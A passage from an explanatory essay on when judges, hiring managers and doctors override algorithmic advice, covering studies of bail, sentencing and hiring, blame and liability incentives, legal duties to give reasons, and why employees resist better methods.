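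About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. The researchers estimate that 69 percent of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same share of defendants at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so it is much less certain than the 90 percent figure.

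Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people they jailed would have misbehaved. This figure is rough, because a small error in the 14.7 percent estimate would change it considerably. Releasing everyone would lower the rate of misconduct but probably increase the number of incidents, because more people would be free.

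Other goals do not seem to explain the judges' poor results. The law in this court allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but the researchers also tested several other goals they might have had. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since those who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial gaps.

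The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was more than luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. If judges had to follow every recommendation, the court would lose the good overrides along with the bad ones. But allowing only the best judges to override requires knowing who they are, and estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for that.

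Judges' experience, political party and law degrees did not predict which of them did well, and neither did how often they overrode the algorithm. The only characteristic that did was having been a police officer. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

### Overrides with and without private information

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges were using private information by modeling the judges' decisions using only facts that the algorithm also had. The model shows how a judge would have done if she had applied her usual habits consistently. Her departures from those habits are useful if her real decisions have better results than the model's, and mostly noise if the results are worse.

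The researchers labeled judges low-skill if they very probably did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Both groups used the shared facts in almost the same way, and the models of both groups' habits did slightly worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own habits, as the clinicians did in the research Kahneman described, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs. The finding that a model can outperform the person it is based on therefore doesn't hold for everyone, even among people who do the same job with the same information.

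The judges mostly made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report, so the researchers could see much of the information that the judges had and the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges gave this information the wrong weight. They were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely than high-skill judges to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, though both of these predicted misconduct.

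Low-skill judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the case before them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other defendants over their next four shifts, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. They had usually not been the ones who released the person arrested. High-skill judges hardly changed their release rates.

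High-skill judges more often released people on conditions such as supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, they said they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while low-skill judges said they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to look at the useful factors. That might work, but if treatment and supervision themselves prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from helping defendants, and better predictions alone would not reproduce that part.

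### Overrides in pursuit of another goal

A professional may also agree with the algorithm's prediction but reject its recommendation. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help judges find low-risk offenders who could stay out of jail and prison. If an offender scored below a cutoff, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative punishment, which Virginia calls diversion.

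Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the recommendations by comparing offenders just below the cutoff, who were recommended for diversion, with offenders just above it, who were not. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Yet judges followed only 44 percent of all diversion recommendations.

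The researchers also compared sentences before and after the scores were introduced, using offenders who were not eligible for a score to account for other changes over time. Judges became more lenient with offenders who had low scores and harsher with those who had high scores, but the overall share of people they locked up did not change. If the scores had helped judges lock up the right people, fewer offenders should have committed new crimes. The researchers found no robust evidence that fewer did, even in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

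Part of the reason is that judges were more lenient with young offenders. Young people reoffend more, so being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert offenders under 23 than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. The scores still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In the researchers' simulation, following every recommendation would have raised it by 15 percentage points.

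Courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes, so Stevenson and Doleac think these judges were probably pursuing a goal that the algorithm left out, rather than mispredicting risk. Many of the judges' overrides count as mistakes if we look only at predictive accuracy, but someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance would not want a more accurate score to change the decision.

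The same argument could apply to bail. Stevenson and Doleac think studies such as Kleinberg's may have counted leniency towards the young as bad prediction. But in the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed age groups separately, so leniency towards the young probably doesn't explain why judges there did worse than the algorithm.

Other overrides in Virginia are harder to defend. Among offenders with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black offenders than white offenders with the same score and recommended sentence. To test whether judges had better information about risk than the algorithm used, the researchers built a second risk score from court records. It did not predict when judges would depart from the first score. This suggests that the overrides did not draw on better information, though a score built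 from records can't include what a judge learned only in the courtroom.

It is also unclear whether Virginia's judges were receiving correct advice. Stevenson and Doleac found that even their own score, built under ideal conditions, explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. Such a score can still sort offenders into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but judges may not have learned much from it that they didn't already know.

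In the version published five years later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again find no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the advice, fewer people would have been incarcerated but young people would have received longer sentences. How far judges should have followed it therefore depends partly on how one weighs lower incarceration against longer sentences for the young, and a track record cannot settle that question.

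### Managers who hire against the test

Businesses often have a simpler goal, and their algorithms may reveal less. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that filled routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and a testing company's proprietary algorithm rated each one green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

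The firms cared most about how long workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training. Among workers who had left, those rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The true differences between applicants were probably larger, because managers presumably hired yellow and red applicants when something else about them looked good. Testing increased the average length of stay by about 15 percent, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that issued the study.

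Managers see how long their hires stay, but never how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues worked around this problem by comparing managers with one another. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who make more exceptions should end up with better workers if they make them only when they know something the test doesn't, and with worse workers if the exceptions come mostly from bias or misplaced confidence.

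Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who appeared to make more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar ratings. Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of the hires, showed no evidence that these managers were hiring less loyal but more productive people.

The study's main weakness is that its data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would look like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. A manager might also make more exceptions because her green applicants were unusually weak in ways the test missed. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems, but nobody randomly assigned managers more or less discretion, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

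The result also describes managers on average. Some exceptions may have been excellent, as with the minority of bail judges, and a firm that banned all exceptions would lose the good ones too.

### Doctors who depart from guidelines

Doctors may also overrule medical guidelines, though these usually come with published reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of how doctors treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that most departures from the guidelines had no basis in measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Published reasons therefore did not prevent poor overrides.

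A 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Angelova and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater expertise, which would make some of these departures sensible. A doctor deciding for her own family knows more about the patient and cares more about the result than usual. But the low-skill judges showed that knowing more doesn't guarantee better overrides.

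The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were reading old cases for a study, whereas a doctor who uses a tool every day has time to change how she responds to it.

### How reliance changes with use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe three patterns that can develop with repeated use of a tool. People may come to accept its advice without thinking (*automation bias*), start to ignore all its warnings because too many are unhelpful (*alert fatigue*), or learn when to trust it.

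Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of a tool into parts that a trial could measure separately. Suppose doctors are right in 70 percent of cases before they ever use a diagnostic tool, 78 percent when they first use it, 74 percent after a year of use, and 66 percent if the hospital then takes it away.

| Effect | Comparison | Change in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Immediate** | First use against never having used it | +8 points |
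| **Habituation** | Long use against first use | −4 points |
| **Global** | Long use against never having used it | +4 points |
| **Skilling** | Losing it after long use against never having used it | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A hospital that tested the tool for a day would expect twice the benefit it eventually gets. The skilling effect matters when the tool breaks down or the doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it. It can also be positive if using the tool has taught her something.

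Many trials can't separate these effects. In a common design, a doctor sees the tool's advice for a randomly chosen group of her patients and not for the rest. But after a year of using the tool, a doctor working without it differs from one who never had it. If the tool had changed her as much as in the example, the trial would show a gain of 8 points, from 66 percent to 74 percent, when the true gain is 4.

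Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. A trial that finds no benefit may therefore have tested a tool that helped at first and then stopped helping, or one that would have helped if doctors had been given more time to learn how to use it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising doctors instead of patients, with some always using the tool, some never using it, and others starting or stopping at different times.

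The evidence from courts is mixed. Virginia's judges seemed to use the risk scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find the scores useful. In a field experiment, Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's advice, and found no evidence that seeing it in one case affected her decisions in later ones. Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

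How much professionals rely on an algorithm can also change when its accuracy doesn't. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, judges changed their decisions even though the predictions had not changed, so they were responding to more than information about risk.

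Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. They went back to their usual practice soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made them follow the algorithm more closely, but misconduct hardly changed, so their decisions were not noticeably better.

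Professionals may not learn from experience alone when to override an algorithm, because they see only some of their mistakes. A judge who frees the wrong person may read about it in the newspaper, but if she jails someone who would have behaved well, she never finds out. Similarly, a hiring manager sees a poor recruit leave but doesn't see a rejected applicant succeed elsewhere. Both can override an algorithm for years and see little evidence in their own cases that they should stop.

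## The private cost of following advice nobody can explain

A judge or hiring manager who learns that an algorithm makes better decisions than she does might still have good reason to ignore it. Better decisions mostly benefit other people, such as employers, patients and the public, while she takes the blame for mistakes. If people blame her more for a mistake she can't explain, she may be safer using her own judgment, even if she makes more mistakes that way.

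### The blame threshold

Suppose a doctor who follows ordinary practice makes the wrong decision in 30 percent of cases, and an algorithm that gives no reasons is wrong in 15 percent. An ordinary error brings her one unit of blame from patients, colleagues or a court. An error that she makes by following the algorithm brings *k* units. Over 100 cases, ordinary practice brings her 30 units of blame and the algorithm's advice brings 15*k*, so following the advice protects her only if

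15*k* < 30, or *k* < 2.

If *k* is 3, following the advice halves her errors but raises her blame from 30 units to 45. A doctor who cares only about avoiding blame will ignore the advice, and 15 more patients in every 100 will get the wrong decision than if she had followed it. Following the advice reduces her blame only if *k* is less than her own error rate divided by the algorithm's. If the algorithm were wrong in only 5 percent of cases, that threshold would be 6.

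Most doctors also care about their patients. If a doctor feels a further *h* units of regret for every error, whatever its cause, she compares 15(*k* + *h*) for following the advice with 30(1 + *h*) for rejecting it, and the threshold for *k* rises to 2 + *h*. If she minds harming a patient as much as the ordinary blame for it (*h* = 1), she will follow the advice until *k* reaches 3.

The calculation so far treats every error she makes with the algorithm as hard to defend, but she can defend a decision in the usual way when the algorithm recommends what she would have done anyway. If the decisions are yes-or-no and she and the algorithm make errors independently, the algorithm alone is right in 25.5 cases out of 100 and she alone is right in 10.5. The threshold is 25.5/10.5, or about 2.4. People may also blame her more than usual for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. If that kind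 of error brings *r* units of blame, she should follow the advice as long as *k* is below 2.4*r*. A doctor who wants to protect herself therefore has to guess whether people would blame her more for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice.

### Being seen to rely on AI

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people use AI less when someone who can affect their career is watching. He hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. After answering, each worker saw an AI's answer, without reasons, and could switch to it. Almog told all of them that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. The job paid $10, and he promised to invite 30 percent of the workers back at double the rate, with scores from a human-resources specialist guiding the choice.

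A third of the workers, chosen at random, knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had instructions to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Switched to the AI's answer, all images** | 30.5% | 26.2% |
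| **Switched when the AI disagreed** | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| **First answer right** | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| **Final answer right** | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in first answers could easily be chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible gave up accuracy to avoid looking dependent on it, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. They didn't become better at choosing when to use the AI. Their gain from it was about what the other group would have gained if 14 percent of that group's switches had been cancelled at random.

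Image concerns explain only part of the under-reliance. Anyone who always took the AI's answer would have been right about 85 percent of the time. Workers whose reliance was hidden scored about 6 points below that, and making reliance visible lowered accuracy by roughly another 3 points.

The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. Almog had 93 of the rehired workers score 20 other workers' profiles, which showed each person's accuracy and reliance on the AI. The scorers could earn more by favouring people who would do well in the next round. Even so, each percentage point of reliance lowered a profile's score by 0.36 points, while each percentage point of accuracy raised it by 1 point, so switching to the AI's answer three times lowered a score slightly more than giving one wrong answer.

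In Almog's model, someone who wants the best possible score should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own, if only accuracy counts. With such a penalty, set at 0.36, she should switch only when she is less than 49 percent sure. Between those two figures, she keeps an answer that she knows is more likely to be wrong than the AI's. The workers didn't go nearly that far, so they may have expected a smaller penalty or cared about being right.

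Evaluators could defend some penalty for switching. A worker who reaches 80 percent with few switches is probably better at identifying blurred images than one who reaches it with many, and 50 images are a small sample. But the evaluators were choosing people for a job in which they would have the AI's help.

Almog also asked workers which trait they would like their public feedback to emphasise. Confidence in their own judgement was the choice of 11.9 percent of workers whose feedback would not mention AI use, compared with 25.8 percent of those who expected it to be mentioned. This suggests that workers feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy or unskilled. However, the instructions had reminded the second group that heavy reliance might worry employers, which may explain some of the difference.

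Half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible learned that Almog had vouched for their track records to the specialist, but they used the AI as little as the other half. Some said that Almog's endorsement raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

All the workers received advice without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether evaluators would forgive reliance on an AI that explained its advice. A half-hour job is also a poor guide to a long career, in which colleagues have other ways to find out how good someone is. But professionals seem to judge one another similarly. Almog cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which doctors thought peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

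### How jurors judge a doctor's choice

Doctors worry about lawsuits as well as their reputations. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist asks about AI-supported decisions, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" The law usually protects a doctor who does what other doctors do. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes legal scholars who concluded that the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions a doctor would have made anyway. Doctors who use it only this way get no benefit when its advice is better than their own judgment.

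Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors would punish doctors as the scholars feared. They recruited 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 after excluding people who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

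Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans surveyed in 2023. Higher ratings in the table mean that the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| What the doctor did | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised** | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
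| **Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice** | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| **Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised** | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| **Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice** | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

When the AI recommends standard care, following it clearly protects the doctor. In the first experiment, accepting that recommendation earned the doctor a rating of 5.77, compared with 3.87 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting it earned a slightly higher rating than rejecting it in 2020, and the two ratings were statistically equivalent in both countries in 2023. If jurors judge this way, a doctor has no legal reason to refuse unusual advice and little legal reason to follow it.

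In the 2020 figures, the AI's support added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while choosing the standard dose added only 0.68. By 2023, the AI's support added only 0.42 points among Americans. They may have become less impressed by AI, though changes in the sample and the wording could also have contributed to the drop.

German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. These doctors thought accepting the unusual recommendation was about as reasonable as accepting the standard one. But they worked at teaching hospitals and may be more comfortable with new methods than court-appointed experts are.

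These results suggest that legal blame for following unusual advice is well below the threshold, but we can't estimate *k* from them because a rating of 3 doesn't mean twice as much blame as a rating of 6. The AI in the story had regulatory approval, and the hospital used it routinely. Jurors might be harsher on a doctor who followed a public chatbot's advice to give an unusual dose. Real jurors would also hear experts argue for each side, and most malpractice cases settle before trial.

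Tobia and colleagues point out that the experiments hold harm constant. In practice, a doctor's risk of liability is the chance that she harms a patient multiplied by the chance that a jury then finds her liable. Correct advice reduces the chance of harm, so following it can lower her risk of liability even if jurors are somewhat harsher when it fails.

Rejecting correct advice can substantially raise the risk of being found legally liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when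 the AI had found it. Although the radiologist made the same mistake each time, participants were about a third more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI than when no AI was mentioned.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants knew how often its all-clears were mistaken, only a third sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

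Radiologists can also protect themselves by showing that they formed their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75 percent thought he had failed in his duty to the patient if he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure was 53 percent if he looked once before the AI's report and again afterwards. The second reading takes time, and in this scenario it didn't help the patient.

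Both radiology experiments concern missed findings. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm usually orders another test, and a patient who turns out to be healthy is unlikely to sue over the extra test. Legal risk therefore gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI when it reports a problem, whether or not it is right. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, notes that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of more tests, and everyone pays for them.

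*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part. The review adds that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, because the profession hasn't yet settled how doctors should normally use AI.

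### Recommendations as a shield

If an error made by following advice brings less blame than an ordinary error, *k* is below 1 and following advice protects the doctor from some blame, whether or not the advice is correct. Suppose it halves her blame, so that *k* is 0.5. If her own judgement is wrong in 30 percent of cases, she could follow an adviser that was wrong in just under 60 percent and still attract less blame on average. For a yes-or-no decision, that adviser is worse than a coin flip.

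Bail in Kentucky may be an example. Judges there already received risk levels of low, moderate or high when a 2011 law began to recommend release without a cash payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright found that judges then became more lenient in marginal cases, though the risk levels had not changed. Before the law, judges had been lenient in only 32 percent of cases, while the law recommended leniency in about 90 percent.

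Albright explains this with a model of how judges' decisions can hurt them. A judge looks bad if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that she was wrong to jail someone who would have behaved. Suppose jailing a defendant harms her by 1 unit, for example through complaints about crowded jails, and a release that goes wrong harms her by 10. If demanding money always means jail, she will demand it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 1 in 10. If she can point to an official recommendation, a bad release may harm her by only 5. She will then release anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 1 in 5, even though her opinion of each defendant's risk has not changed.

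Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges hardly needed a score to know that these defendants were low risk, so learning about risk is unlikely to be the only reason they became more lenient.

However, Albright observed judges' decisions, not whether they were blamed for them. Some judges may have felt they ought to do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, even though a few words on the phone were enough of a reason. The evidence for blame is anecdotal. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics demanded the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment.

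Kentucky's tool was a checklist that added up points, so its scoring was easy to follow. If Albright is right, though, the protection it offered came from the legislature's authority and had little to do with whether anyone could follow the scoring. Almog's freelancers had no such authority to point to, which may be why scrutiny made them rely less on an algorithm, while the judges seeking re-election had followed theirs more closely.

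### Choosing not to see the reasons

A missing explanation can be useful to the person taking the advice, because she can't be blamed, or blame herself, for reasons she never saw. The economist Alex Chan tested this in experiments described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. He had people act as loan officers and decide which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* that there were 2,512 participants, who could also override the AI and approve both loans.

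About 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when Chan offered one. The loan reviewers mentioned earlier earned more if the loan was repaid, which gave them a reason to follow the AI even if it was treating borrowers unfairly. They were keener than others to see the prediction but skipped the explanation more often, especially after hearing that it might involve race or gender. When Chan drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

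Chan then replaced the borrowers' race, gender and similar details with arbitrary facts. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, which suggests that the people paid for repayment had skipped explanations partly to avoid having to choose between their bonus and treating borrowers fairly, not just to save time. But the 10-point gap can't account for everyone who skipped the explanation, and many may not have thought it worth reading.

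A second experiment supports that more innocent reason. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether an AI had rated a borrower as high risk because of a two-year gap in employment. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants would know to discount the rating if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6 percent, and it rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan took them through the logic. No bonus conflicted with fairness here, so these participants had just failed to see how the explanation would help them use what they knew.

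### Legal duties to give reasons

If the people using an algorithm would sometimes rather not know the reasons for its advice, the people affected by that advice can't rely on them to ask. Some laws therefore require reasons, but they differ in how much explanation they require.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require a lender that turns down an applicant to give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must name the factors that actually counted against her, such as the age of the car she wants to borrow against, and can't just say that her score was too low. It must name these factors even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to say how or why they counted. A lender can therefore meet the duty with advice that is unexplained in the sense used here, as long as it can work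 out which factors mattered. That can be difficult with a complicated model.

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, sets a different kind of limit. A judge who had seen Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, sentenced him to six years in prison. The program's maker kept the formula secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program produced it. The court upheld the sentence, but said that a score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give reasons that would support the sentence without the score, and must receive written warnings about the program's limitations.

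This protects defendants from a sentence that rests on a secret formula. It also limits the use of even an excellent score, because a judge must have enough other reasons for the sentence and so may not need the score. In practice, judges have so much discretion that a score could influence them and they could still list other reasons afterwards.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law gives people in that position a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court said that the credit-rating company must explain, in terms the customer can understand, how it actually used the customer's data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not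 enough. If the company claims that this information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model, even if nobody understands the model. The customer might learn that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. She could then check whether that bill was hers, but she still wouldn't know whether the model was right to give it so much weight.

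Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to decisions that a person makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. If such a decision seriously affects someone, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

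The best argument for these duties is that the person affected often has private information that could correct a mistake. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of an unpaid debt can show that the debt belongs to someone with the same name. The lender's good track record doesn't help her, because it only shows that the lender is usually right about other people. Reasons can also expose unlawful discrimination, which Chan's loan officers had a financial motive to overlook. And someone facing prison may fairly demand a justification they can dispute, even if a secret formula would be more accurate on average.

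The harm done by a duty to give reasons depends on how much accuracy the decision-maker gives up to comply. Suppose a bank complies by replacing an opaque model that is wrong about 150 applicants in 1,000 with a simpler one that is wrong about 180. The duty then reduces total errors only if applicants use the reasons to get more than 30 mistakes corrected. They will challenge only refusals, because nobody complains about getting a loan they can't repay. The duty does much less harm if the bank can keep the opaque model and still tell applicants which facts counted against them.

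A duty to give reasons can also raise the blame threshold's *k*. A doctor who must write down a medical justification for every treatment has nothing to write when her only reason is that the algorithm is usually right. If the treatment fails, the missing justification will count against her. She can protect herself by ignoring the advice, or by following it and writing down a reason that didn't persuade her.

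## Who loses inside an organisation when the advice is followed

A doctor who ignores an algorithm to protect herself from blame decides alone, but several people usually take part in a company's decisions. Better advice for one of them can reduce another's income or influence. The person who stands to lose may also be the one the boss asks to assess the advice.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. Suppose the owner of a chain must approve the site of every new shop, but knows nothing about the towns and approves whatever his regional manager suggests. The owner has formal authority, but the manager has real authority.

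In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner can't tell which sites would lose him money, so he does better by accepting the manager's favourite than by picking a site himself. He accepts it even if he can't verify anything she tells him, in which case her proposal is itself unexplained advice. An algorithm that recommends sites directly to the owner therefore competes with the manager's advice.

To see what she stands to lose, let *E* be the chance that the owner finds out which site is best for him, and *e* the chance that the manager finds out which is best for her. Her favourite site is worth *b* to her, and the owner's favourite is worth a fraction *β* of that on average. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

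*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb*.

Suppose *b* is 100, *e* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.3, because the owner's favourite sites tend to mean more work for her. If good advice raises *E* from 0.2 to 0.7, her expected benefit falls from 70 to 45. If their interests were closer, with *β* at 0.9, the same advice would raise her expected benefit from 82 to 87. For a given *e*, better information for the owner lowers her expected benefit whenever *β* is less than *e*.

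Aghion and Tirole show that the same comparison determines whether a subordinate will share information that helps the boss investigate. When *β* is below *e*, she withholds it. This manager therefore has a good reason not to help when an owner asks her to supply local data for the algorithm or report on how well it works.

The owner can lose something too, because the manager will investigate less if she expects him to overrule her. If her effort costs her 50*e*², her best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*, so *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.7. In the 30 percent of cases where the owner still doesn't know which site is best, the manager will usually have nothing to suggest. Some bosses may therefore have good reason to leave decisions to their staff.

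Aghion and Tirole don't discuss algorithms, and applying their theory here assumes that the owner believes the advice. If he approves an algorithm's recommendations as blindly as he used to approve the manager's, real authority passes to whoever chose the algorithm's objective.

### A better way to cut pentagons

The best evidence that employees keep good methods from their bosses concerns a cutting tool, not an algorithm. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, studied factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, which make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Workers cut the standard ball's 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons from sheets of artificial leather by bringing a hydraulic press down on a hand-held die.

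The researchers invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. The die reduced the cost of material for pentagons by about 7 percent and total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry where profit margins average 8 percent. Even if a factory paid its cutters for the extra time the new die took, the median factory would save $413 a month and recover all its costs in 43 days.

In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 factories chosen at random. Fifteen months later, only five of them had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The researchers asked 18 factories that had not adopted it for their main reason, and 10 said that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

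The cutters had a reason to be unwilling. More than 90 percent of factories paid them by the piece and did not reward them for saving material. In later tests, cutters took about 27 percent longer to cut a sheet of pentagons with the new die. Pentagons take up roughly a third of cutting time, so a cutter on an unchanged piece rate would earn about 8 percent less per hour, while the owner would keep the savings on material.

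One large factory that had not been given any of the dies bought 40. Unusually, it paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

In September 2013, the researchers randomly divided the 31 original factories still in business into two groups. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 factories, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a month's earnings (about $150 and $120) if the workers showed the owner that they could use the die well. Thirteen factories in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the offer had adopted it, and none of the 13 without the offer had.

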